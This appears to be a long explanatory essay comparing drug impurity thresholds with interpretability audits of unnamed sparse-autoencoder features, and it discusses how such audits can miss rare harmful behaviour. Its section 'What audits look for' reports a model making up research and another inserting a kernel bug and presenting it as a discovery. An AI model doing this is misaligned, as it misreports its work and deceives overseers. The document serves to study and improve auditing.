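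| Daily dose of the drug | Report above | Identify above | Qualify above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 1 µg (0.1%) | 5 µg (0.5%) | 10 µg (1%) |
| 10 mg | 10 µg (0.1%) | 20 µg (0.2%) | 50 µg (0.5%) |
| 50 mg | 50 µg (0.1%) | 100 µg (0.2%) | 200 µg (0.4%) |
| 500 mg | 500 µg (0.1%) | 1,000 µg (0.2%) | 1,000 µg (0.2%) |
| 1.9 g | 950 µg (0.05%) | 2,000 µg (0.11%) | 3,000 µg (0.16%) |
| 3 g | 1,500 µg (0.05%) | 3,000 µg (0.1%) | 4,500 µg (0.15%) |

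The permitted percentages mostly fall as the dose rises, but the permitted amounts grow. Someone who takes 1.9 grams of a drug a day may swallow 400 times as much of an unidentified substance as someone who takes 1 milligram. If harm depends on the amount taken, this difference is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. FDA lists the limits without deriving them from toxicity data. The reason for the difference is probably practical, since removing the last hundredth of a percent from a large dose would be difficult and expensive.

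FDA gives the example of a drug with four degradation products and a maximum dose of 50 milligrams a day. Each threshold is the lower of a percentage of the dose and a fixed amount. The identification threshold is 0.2% of the dose, or 100 micrograms, because that is less than the fixed amount of 2 milligrams. The qualification threshold is the fixed amount of 200 micrograms, because 0.5% of the dose would be 250 micrograms.

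| Measured level | Reported level | Daily intake | Above identification threshold? | Above qualification threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Not reported | 20 µg | No | No |
| 0.2143% | 0.2% | 100 µg | No | No |
| 0.349% | 0.3% | 150 µg | Yes | No |
| 0.550% | 0.6% | 300 µg | Yes | Yes |

Strictly, 0.2143% of 50 milligrams is 107 micrograms, but the company rounds before comparing the result with the identification threshold. A substance measured at 0.249% would avoid identification for the same reason.

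Chemists have no pure sample of an unidentified substance to calibrate the detector with, so they often assume that it produces the same signal, weight for weight, as the drug. If it produces half the signal, the product measured at 0.349% actually makes up about 0.7% of the drug, or 350 micrograms a day, well above the qualification threshold. FDA notes that a company may need to measure the amount again for this reason once it has identified the substance, but a substance that stays unidentified doesn't get that correction.

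For the product at 0.3%, the company first tries to find the structure. If it can't, it can try to lower the level to 0.2%, for example with more protective packaging. If that also fails, the product may stay in the medicine because its level is below the qualification threshold. For the product at 0.6%, the company has to lower the daily intake to 200 micrograms or provide safety data. FDA suggests considering one test for small mutations, another for chromosome damage, and a toxicity study in one animal species, usually lasting 14 to 90 days. If these show no effects that would matter in patients, the product counts as qualified.

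At a daily dose of 500 milligrams, both thresholds are 0.2%. A company that can neither identify a product above that level nor reduce it below that level must show that the product is safe.

### "Unidentified A"

Every approved medicine has a specification, a list of limits that each batch must meet. A degradation product with its own entry on the list is called "specified", even if nobody has identified it. For an unidentified product, FDA recommends a label that describes only how the substance behaves in the test, such as "unidentified A" or "unidentified with relative retention of 0.9". The second label means that the substance's peak appears after nine-tenths of the time taken by a reference peak, usually the drug's. Such labels let chemists recognise the peak in the next batch without suggesting that anyone understands the substance.

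The entry also has a numerical limit, which may not exceed the level the company has qualified. If there is no safety concern, the company bases the limit on the levels its own manufacturing process produces, allowing for normal variation and for increases during the shelf life. Large variation between batches may mean the process is out of control, even if every batch is below the limit. Companies must report results as numbers, because FDA does not accept phrases such as "meets limit".

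If a company cannot identify a substance present above the identification threshold, it should submit a summary of its unsuccessful laboratory attempts and explain how it estimated the amount and what it assumed. A reviewer can then tell a substance that several methods failed to identify from one that nobody examined closely. Each substance without its own entry is subject to a general limit, the identification threshold, and the total is also limited.

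### Qualified by the batches already tested

A company can qualify a substance without identifying it. If the batches used in adequate animal studies or clinical trials contained unidentified A, FDA considers the level in those batches qualified, because the animals or patients took it along with the drug. Companies therefore have good reason to record the impurities in each test batch at the time of use.

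The permitted level can be higher than the level in the test batch if the tested doses were higher than the patient's. Suppose rats received ten times the patient's dose, adjusted for body weight, from a batch containing 0.3% unidentified A. They took in ten times as much A, by the same adjustment, as a patient would from a tablet with the same percentage. This resembles a safety margin, except that the company compares doses and doesn't need to know which protein the substance acts on. FDA also expects the company to consider how large the increase in the permitted level is.

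Testing the whole mixture is not very sensitive. If 20 rats take it and none falls ill, the exact formula behind the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of illness at about 14%. A trial with 1,000 patients lowers the bound to 0.3%, but only for harms that appear during the trial and that doctors don't blame on the drug or the disease. Cancer usually takes longer than a trial to develop, which is one reason for the separate mutation tests.

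The argument also depends on the peak being the same substance in every batch. Two substances can leave a column at the same time, so a change in manufacturing could replace one with the other without changing the chart. FDA asks companies to show that their methods can tell degradation products apart, using samples exposed to light, heat, humidity, acid, alkali and oxygen where appropriate. Companies should also compare commercial batches with earlier ones and discuss any differences.

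### Adding up the parts

Thresholds apply only to substances that produce a peak. To look for missing material, chemists use mass balance, which the ICH stability guideline Q1A(R2) defines. They add the amount of remaining drug to the amounts of all degradation products and check how close the sum comes to the starting amount, allowing for measurement error.

Suppose a tablet starts with 50 milligrams of drug. Two years later, chemists find 48.5 milligrams, or 97%, and degradation products that amount to 1.2%. The total is 98.2%, which leaves 1.8%, or 900 micrograms, unexplained. A degradation product may have evaporated, stuck to the container, stayed in the chromatography column or barely registered on the detector.

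On its own, mass balance is too coarse to enforce the thresholds. The missing 900 micrograms is nine times the identification threshold for this dose, but if each measurement of the drug can be off by 1%, most of the gap could be error. Mass balance could not detect a missing product at 0.3%. It works better in stress tests, where chemists deliberately destroy perhaps a tenth of the drug. If the new peaks then account for only 6% of the original amount, the chemists know they are missing something large. A sum close to 100% is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because an overestimate of one product can hide the absence of another.

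ICH has been merging its stability guidelines into one, and released a draft, *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), in April 2025. Japan's medicines regulator, PMDA (2026), still showed it as a draft in a status list dated 30 July 2026, but GMP Publishing has since reported that ICH adopted it at a meeting in Prague.

### The unusually potent impurity

A fixed threshold fails if a substance does harm in amounts below it. FDA therefore makes an exception for degradation products that a company suspects of being unusually potent. The company should develop a method sensitive enough to measure them at the level where they need to be controlled, even if that is far below the identification threshold. FDA may also expect a lower qualification threshold if degradation products in the same class of drugs have harmed patients.

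Nobody can infer from an unidentified peak alone that the substance behind it is dangerous at a millionth of a gram, so the suspicion has to come from other knowledge. In practice, chemists use what they know about the drug, the ingredients and the manufacturing steps to predict which substances might form, then look for the dangerous ones.

When they fail to make the prediction, the thresholds give no protection. In June 2018 a customer of Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer of the blood pressure drug valsartan, complained about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. The substance was N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals, and it had apparently been forming since the company changed its process in about 2012. Recalls began in July 2018, and US regulators set a limit of 96 nanograms a day. For impurities left over from synthesis, a related guideline,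 Q3A, sets the reporting threshold at 0.05%. At valsartan's top daily dose of 320 milligrams, that is 160 micrograms, nearly 1,700 times the NDMA limit. The most contaminated tablets contained roughly 20 micrograms, so the thresholds alone would have given a company no reason to report the peak. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer.

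### 1.5 micrograms a day

For impurities that may cause mutations, regulators use a much lower limit, the threshold of toxicological concern. Toxicologists developed it to set a safe intake for any unstudied chemical. ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7(R2), sets the limit at 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine that people take for more than ten years.

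The limit comes from animal cancer studies of other chemicals. For each chemical, toxicologists estimate the TD50, the daily dose at which half the animals develop tumours, and use the most sensitive species and the most sensitive part of the body. They then assume that risk falls in proportion to dose. A risk of 1 in 2 is 50,000 times a risk of 1 in 100,000, so they divide the TD50 by 50,000. ICH works this through for ethylene oxide, a chemical with its own cancer data:

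21.3 mg/kg a day ÷ 50,000 = about 0.43 µg/kg a day

0.43 µg/kg × 50 kg body weight = about 21.3 µg a day

That is 14 times the default limit, so a company with good data on its impurity can often justify a higher intake. The default corresponds to a TD50 of 1.25 milligrams per kilogram. The same calculation gives 1.5 micrograms for a person weighing 60 kilograms but 1.25 micrograms for the 50-kilogram person in ICH's example, so the figure is rough.

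ICH also assumes that cancer risk depends on the total amount taken over a lifetime. A dose of 1.5 micrograms a day for 70 years adds up to 38.3 milligrams. Taken over one month, the same total would be 1,270 micrograms a day, but ICH allows only 120. It allows 20 micrograms a day for treatments of one to twelve months and 10 micrograms a day for treatments of one to ten years.

The accepted risk is a policy choice. ICH sets it at one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime for marketed drugs and one per million early in clinical development, when nobody yet knows whether the drug works. For comparison, more than one person in three develops cancer at some point.

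ICH excludes three classes of chemical from the default because they are so potent that even 1.5 micrograms could carry a significant risk. The classes are aflatoxin-like compounds, N-nitroso compounds such as NDMA, and alkyl-azoxy compounds.

M7 deals mainly with substances whose structure is known but whose cancer risk is not. Chemists first use computer models to predict from the structure whether a substance will cause mutations in bacteria. If neither a rule-based model nor a statistical model flags the substance, ICH accepts that it is of no mutagenic concern, without a laboratory test. If the substance is flagged, the company can either keep it below the limit or test it in bacteria, and a negative result from a properly conducted test takes precedence over the models' predictions.

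An unidentified substance has no known structure to put into a model. In the 50 milligram drug, it could reach 100 micrograms a day without anyone having to identify it, which is 67 times the default limit for a mutagen. ICH narrows this gap by asking companies to also assess potential impurities, which the chemistry makes likely even if no one has detected them. Protection from cancer caused by an unidentified substance therefore depends mostly on how well chemists understand the process that produced it.

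### Objections to the 1.5 microgram limit

Some toxicologists think the limit is far too strict. Cells repair damaged DNA, and the body breaks down many chemicals before they reach the DNA, so a small dose may do no harm. In 2007 Roche recalled the HIV drug Viracept in Europe because some batches contained ethyl methanesulfonate, a known mutagen. Patients had taken up to roughly 3 milligrams a day, some 2,000 times the default limit. In later experiments, mice received several hundred times the patients' dose, adjusted for weight, without a detectable rise in mutations. ICH accepts that such "practical thresholds" exist. Where the data show one, a company can set its limit by dividing the highest dose without an effect by safety factors. Without such data, the straight line remains the default. That seems right for an unstudied substance, since nobody has shown that cells can repair the damage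 it does.

Another complaint is that the number looks more exact than it is. European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH M7 Mutagenic impurities* equates the threshold with a "virtually safe dose", but ICH calls the translation of a 1 in 100,000 risk into a dose a "highly hypothetical concept" that does not indicate the actual risk, which it expects to be much lower. Nobody could check the risk figure by counting cases, because more than 33,000 of every 100,000 people will develop cancer anyway, and chance alone would move that total by about 150.

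The limit may also be too lenient. It is based on tested chemicals, and an untested one might be more potent than any of them. One counterargument is that researchers tend to run cancer studies on chemicals they already suspect, so the tested ones are probably more potent than average. Excluding the three most potent classes also helps, but only if chemists know enough about a substance to rule out that it belongs to one. For an unidentified peak, they have to argue from the manufacturing process, for example that nothing in it could produce an N-nitroso compound.

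The limit also applies to each impurity separately. Where a drug's specification lists three or more mutagenic impurities without cancer data, ICH caps their total at 5 micrograms a day for long-term use. Two such impurities can add up to 3 micrograms, and breakdown products that form in the finished medicine have no total limit. ICH does not apply M7 retrospectively, so companies have to reassess older medicines only when something relevant changes or new evidence gives specific cause for concern. The first version dates from 2014, after valsartan's manufacturing process had changed.

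ICH is now working on this part of the rules. RAPS's *ICH announces new topics, draft guidelines for consultation* reported that the council adopted a new concept paper on mutagenic impurities after its Madrid meeting. In July 2026 PMDA listed a third revision of M7 and an addendum on nitrosamines, the group that includes NDMA, as in preparation. Q3B(R2) was still in force twenty years after publication.

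### Substances from the packaging

The strictest rule for unidentified substances is still a draft. ICH's *Guideline for Extractables and Leachables* (2025), or Q3E, covers leachables, which are chemicals that migrate into a medicine from its packaging, manufacturing equipment or a device such as an inhaler. Q3B does not cover chemicals that leach from the container. FDA's *Q3E Guideline for Extractables and Leachables* (2025) released the draft for US comment in November, marked as not for implementation. The American College of Toxicology (ACT, 2025) reported that the experts hoped to finish "ideally by June 2027".

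Here a company starts from the daily amount at which an unknown substance might be a safety concern, whatever the drug's dose. This "safety concern threshold" is the lower of two limits: the mutation limit from M7 and a new limit for other kinds of toxicity, which ICH derived from acceptable daily intakes for about 330 potential leachables.

| Length of treatment | By mouth | By injection into a vein |
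|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 1.5 µg a day | 1.5 µg a day |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 µg a day | 10 µg a day |
| 1 month to 1 year | 20 µg a day | 12 µg a day |
| Up to 1 month | 120 µg a day | 26 µg a day |

The laboratory converts the limit of 1.5 micrograms a day into a concentration above which it must identify, measure and report every leachable. For a patient who injects 2 millilitres a day for life, that concentration is 0.75 micrograms per millilitre. Because the detector may respond weakly to an unknown substance, the laboratory should multiply this figure by an uncertainty factor, typically no greater than 0.5. A factor of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.375 micrograms per millilitre. The draft applies this correction before a substance is identified, whereas Q3B applies it afterwards.

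For a 50 milligram tablet that people take for life, a degradation product can reach 100 micrograms a day before anyone has to identify it, but under the draft a leachable can reach only about 1.5 micrograms. One argument for the difference is that a degradation product comes from a drug that companies have tested extensively, and chemists can often guess what it is. A chemical from a rubber stopper has no such relation to the drug. The draft sets separate, lower limits for highly potent leachables such as benzo(a)pyrene, and companies must test specifically for these if the material might contain them.

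Above the threshold, ICH expects companies to identify the substance, but it sometimes accepts a partial identification. A company with only a tentative structure must justify stopping there and show that the known part is enough to judge the toxicity. It may also use data on a very similar chemical. If the evidence is still insufficient, the company can replace the material, run new toxicity tests or argue that the medicine's benefit outweighs the risk.

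## What is an unnamed network feature, and how do audits handle it now?

A program is a definite list of instructions and a drug is a definite molecule, but a network's activity has no ready-made parts. Auditors therefore have to construct features before they can examine any, and their method affects how many features end up without a name.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces one list of activity numbers per token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the lists from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. If x is one such list, the autoencoder approximates it by

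x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is that feature's activity on the token, b is a fixed offset and F is the number of features in the dictionary. To find a feature's activity, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

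loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)·‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the features' total activity, so it pushes most of them to zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The formula has no term for meaning, but researchers hope that directions that rebuild the activity using few features at a time will also be ones that people can describe. Sometimes they are, as with one feature in the largest dictionary that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

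The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest dictionary was dead, leaving roughly 12 million live features. Calling a feature dead is also a claim based on zero events. By the rule of three, such a feature could still be active up to 300 times in every billion tokens, which a widely used model processes quickly.

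### Who writes the labels

Nobody can study 12 million features by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applied a common procedure to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. A language model received passages that activate a feature to different degrees and wrote a label describing the feature. To test the label, a language model given only the label and a set of passages predicted which segments would activate the feature. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the feature's real activity.

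They tried three models as label writers:

| Model that wrote the labels | Average score | Share of labels scoring above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.19 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 80% |

Weng and colleagues treat a feature as interpretable to people if its score is above 0.2. By that standard, between 20% and 57% of features had no good label, depending on which of three models wrote the labels. The standard is lenient, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a feature's activity. The three models date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably write better labels.

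Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a label fits the text that activates the feature, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). A high rating means that the concept is present when the feature is active, but the feature may also be inactive when the concept is present. A feature labelled "deception" could score 3 every time and still be inactive during half of a model's deceptions, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from its inactivity that the model wasn't deceiving.

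### A binary without source code

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled binary. The network's parameters, the numbers that training fixes, correspond to the binary, and its activity to the running program's memory. A feature corresponds to a variable, one meaningful item in that memory. On this view, an auditor who can't divide the activity into features is like an analyst with a memory dump who can't tell where one variable stops and the next begins.

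The comparison explains why auditors want features at all, but it is imperfect in several ways. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah himself notes that programmers write source code and then compile it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the parameters. An analyst studying a binary is also trying to recover what somebody meant by a variable that usually had a name once. There may be no right answer to recover for a network feature, because it never had a name.

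The list of a network's parts is also less reliable than the list of a program's. Unless the code is obfuscated, a disassembler divides a binary into the same blocks each time, and together the blocks make up the whole program. Ciubotariu's rule that every block must be clean depends on this. Two dictionaries of features for the same network can differ, and neither accounts for all of the network's activity. An auditor who checked every feature in a dictionary would therefore still not have cleared the whole network.

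### Why a feature may have no name

Many features are unnamed only because nobody has tried to interpret them. Weng and colleagues call training and interpreting everything "prohibitively expensive". When someone has tried to interpret a feature and failed, there are at least four possible reasons.

The label may be bad. DeepSeek-R1 wrote passing labels for far more features than QwQ-32B did, which means that many of the features QwQ-32B failed to describe can be described. This explanation is the easiest to test, and an auditor should try several label writers before calling a feature unnamed.

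Or the feature may mix several meanings. A dictionary with too few entries may use one direction for unrelated things, and then no short phrase fits. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before the concept gets its own feature, so rare concepts are the most likely to share one. Directions also overlap, because a network represents more concepts than its activity has dimensions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interference between two features as the product of how far their directions overlap, how often both are active at once, and how strongly. A pair that often interacts weakly can score the same as a pair that rarely interacts but does so strongly. An auditor should worry more about the second pair, since a random sample of text may contain no example of the interaction.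 Some overlap is meaningful. Models can represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and a single direction cut from that circle would be hard to describe.

A feature may also be an artefact of the dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams cite studies in which separate training runs produced different dictionaries. A direction that appears in one run but not the next may reflect a compromise in the autoencoder's training, in which case looking for its meaning would waste time. But the auditor can't drop it, because the activity it accounted for is still in the network, and another dictionary will divide that activity differently.

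Finally, the network may use a concept that people lack. In the discussion under a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one commenter imagined a feature for "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as people define it. The label "harmful intent" would score very well but would be wrong in exactly the cases where the two concepts differ. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops fight with "schmonor", which is almost honour, and who needs to understand schmonor to predict what they will do.

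So a feature of this kind may have a name that is slightly wrong. If it has no name, an auditor could establish that only by elimination. Good label writers would have to fail to describe it, the same direction would have to appear in separate training runs, it would have to remain a single feature in a larger dictionary, and changing its activity would have to change the output consistently. Even then, someone might later find a better label.

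### What the dictionary leaves out

Some of the network's activity isn't captured by any feature, named or unnamed. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary. A chemist who could account for only 65% of a tablet would keep looking for the rest. The auditor's task is harder in one respect, because the unexplained activity doesn't show up as peaks that can be counted, as unidentified chemicals can.

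The model uses part of the remainder. Weng and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the rise in loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token. The loss rose by 0.07 when they replaced the output of one component, and by 1.09 when they replaced the running total that each layer passes to the next. If they measured loss in natural logarithms, as is usual, the second increase means that the model gave the correct token about a third of the probability it had given before.

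A small remainder would not show that an autoencoder had found the right features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They had chosen the directions themselves, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When all directions were equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

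They then made some directions much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were the most common ones. This is the worst pattern of misses for an auditor, because a harmful behaviour with a rare trigger would probably involve a rare direction. Real networks are not random directions added together, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the training formula gives a reason to expect the same bias, because a rare direction contributes little to the average error.

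### Scores for partly random features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared normal autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the weights that decide when each feature is active stayed random. In the third, the directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random start, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

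| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The weakened versions did nearly as well on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

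The version that could move a little is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with something the model really uses. That is high for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activity, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These autoencoders had probably learned something real, which weakens the claim that high scores reflect only chance. The scores still aren't a reliable guide to individual features, because a label that scores well describes the text that activates a direction without showing that the network treats the direction as a unit. Almost any direction that is active on similar passages could get a good label.

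### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which starts from the words and looks for the directions that go with them. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

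J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Combined with the step that turns final activity into words, J gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "fraud" makes the model more likely to output "fraud" at some point, though not necessarily as the next word. An auditor can read the strongest directions at any moment as a short list of words, without training a dictionary or writing labels.

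Typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activity, but they affect the model's answers more than that share suggests. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped part of its internal representation to try to make it name a different one. Swapping the part that lines up with word directions put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest, which holds about 93% of the variance of a typical concept, did so in 5%.

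The paper reports that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features line up with the word directions, and that the others are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. People can often describe those features, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of a network is unnameable. The lens measures what the model is disposed to put into words, not what an outside observer could describe. It also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

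The model can use a concept without the concept's name appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude to predict the next word of a passage about past events, it chose a verb in the right tense, but "past" never appeared. The word did appear when they asked about the time of the events. A harmful concept could also be used without its name appearing, and the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the word directions.

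### What audits look for

The same paper describes how Anthropic used the lens on its own models. In one episode, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the developer's report on the model's tests), an auditing agent gave the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and described other research that it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so it had apparently taken them for an attack. In another, an auditor asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. The model failed, then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add".

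An auditor can act on words like these because they suggest a known kind of wrongdoing. Safe-SAIL starts from known concerns more explicitly. Weng and colleagues picked four domains: pornography, politics, violence, and terror. They collected 10,000 pairs of queries, in which one query contains a sensitive concept and the other is as similar as possible without it. A feature passes their filter if it is active on enough of the sensitive queries and on few enough of the others. They then labelled and scored the 1,758 features that passed. One of their dictionaries alone has 20,480 features.

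A feature that fails the filter gets no label, and the framework does nothing further with it. The feature may be harmless, or it may matter to a domain outside the four that were chosen. Safe-SAIL reports no safety verdict on these features, and Anthropic's case studies report none on the activity outside the lens. The case studies show how a developer uses a signal that already has a name, but they don't establish what developers' system cards report about features with no known concern attached.

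Even when a feature has a name, deciding whether it is harmful takes judgement. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and flaws in code, but warned against reading too much into them, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. It needs some such representation to summarise a crime novel. Similarly, whether the file-deleting code in cmd.exe is harmful depends on how it is used.

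### Should auditors use autoencoders to look for the unknown?

In the DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well autoencoder features detect a known concept, a user's intent to cause harm. Some requests contained a jailbreak, which is text that tries to get round the model's safeguards. They compared the features with a linear probe, a single weighting of the network's activity fitted directly to labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training set.

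The probe was nearly perfect even on the new examples, and the best single feature did worse. Combinations of five or more features almost matched the probe on familiar data but transferred less well to the new examples, the opposite of what the team had expected from good features. The model's activity clearly contained information about harmful intent, but no single feature in the dictionary captured it cleanly. The team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Together with other groups' negative results, these findings led the team to put less work into autoencoders.

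Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results concern detection tasks, in which someone has to name the concept before the test starts. They think the positive results concern discovery tasks, in which the concept is the output, and that auditors can use autoencoders to find unexpected concepts that bias a model. The DeepMind test contains a small example in their favour. Using the features, the team found that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and cleaned the data. The team added that simpler methods could plausibly have found the same thing.

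The interpretability researcher Sam Marks raised a different objection to the test. He argued that even an autoencoder that split the activity perfectly into human concepts might not beat a probe, so the result is weak evidence about whether the decomposition is complete. His logic is probably right. But he granted that people who had hoped for "enumerative safety", which requires exhaustive and accurate interpretation of a network, had reason to reconsider.

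The two camps disagree less once the auditor's purpose is clear. If the auditor is looking for leads, a missed feature is a lost opportunity and a false lead only wastes some time, because each lead can be checked by other means. Peng and colleagues have a good case for this use. A clean verdict requires knowing how often the autoencoder misses features, and nobody has measured that for concepts no one has thought of. The closest evidence is the artificial test, where most designs missed more than nine directions in ten. An autoencoder used for a clean verdict resembles the template detector, which could answer only "yes" or "don't know".

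### A certificate for the reconstruction

Auditors could at least try to limit how much the dictionary leaves out. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for this. They run the model with the activity at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, and use its performance to put a ceiling on the original model's average prediction loss:

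R(original) ≤ R(substitute) + ε + Δ × η

R is the average loss on text of the kind sampled. The substitute may use only a pool of features that were active on an earlier calibration sample. The term ε is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is the share of inputs that need a feature from outside the pool, and Δ is the widest range the loss can cover. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal calculate Δ, measure the other terms on fresh data, and add an allowance for chance. With 10,000 test sequences and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 4.4% of Δ.

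They obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, meaning that the ceiling is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. This is a modest standard. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, and a ceiling of 14 bits would count as informative even though a useful model's loss is only a few bits. They point out that measuring the original model directly would give a tighter ceiling but would not test the autoencoder. In Llama-3-8B, the later layers were much easier to certify than the early and middle ones, which is a problem for auditors who study the middle layers because they expect to find abstract concepts there.

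Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal exclude the meaning of individual features from their certificate, so a dictionary full of unnamed features can pass. The certificate also concerns an average. If a harmful behaviour appeared in one sequence in a million and the reconstruction completely removed the activity behind it, ε would rise by at most a millionth of Δ. The allowance for chance is more than 40,000 times as large, so an auditor would get practically the same certificate whether or not the model had the behaviour.

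## Does sandbox testing carry over to unnamed features?

A malware analyst can run a program he can't read, and an auditor can similarly test a feature without naming it. The auditor records when the feature is active, changes its activity and checks what happens to the network's output.

The first step is an activation survey. The auditor runs the network on a large, varied set of inputs and records the feature's activity on every token, much as a sandbox monitor records a trace. The record shows how often the feature is active, how strongly, and on what text. In the second step, ablation, the auditor removes the feature's contribution and lets the rest of the network carry on. In the third, steering, the auditor adds to it. If x is the activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and f(x) is the feature's activity, the network continues from x′ instead of x:

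ablation: x′ = x − f(x)·d

steering: x′ = x + s·d

Here s is the amount the auditor chooses to add. The auditor then compares the outputs with those of an unchanged run.

Like a sandbox, the survey covers only the inputs someone tried. If a harmful behaviour needs a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, a random survey of 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. Ablation has the same weakness, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing on an input where it was already zero. Only steering can test a feature that was never active in the survey.

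### Forcing an untaken branch

Steering a feature resembles multipath malware analysis, which changes a program's data so that it takes a branch it would otherwise skip. Both let the tester see what a dormant part does without finding its trigger.

An auditor has a large advantage over a malware analyst. Anyone who holds a network's parameters can read every activation, and the network cannot detect this because copying a number doesn't change the calculation. The auditor can also repeat a run exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, by always selecting the most likely next token. If the auditor then changes only one feature, any difference in the output comes from that change. Malware analysts rarely get such a clean comparison, since clocks, servers and other programs vary from run to run.

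However, the forced state may be one that no real input produces. Steering can cause this because it raises one direction and leaves all the others unchanged. Multipath tools can cause the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily it happens. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They also tried three popular methods on trained models, including one that replaces activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction. All three moved the activity away from its natural range.

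To show why this matters, the researchers built a tiny network that sorts inputs into class A or class B. It sums the outputs of three units and outputs "A" if the total is above zero. The first or second unit is active on natural A inputs, no unit is active on natural B inputs, and the third unit is never active on either. The researchers then steered two B inputs by adding the average difference between A and B. The network output "A" both times, as expected if that difference were the direction for A. But for one of the inputs, the whole total came from the third unit. That result seemed to confirm the hypothesis even though the network had used a route that no natural input takes.

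An extended version of the network has the opposite problem. The same forced state gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unexpected third answer in others, so a tester who tried only the first kind would think forcing the state was safe. Grant and colleagues advise testing in several contexts and reporting how far the forced state is from natural ones.

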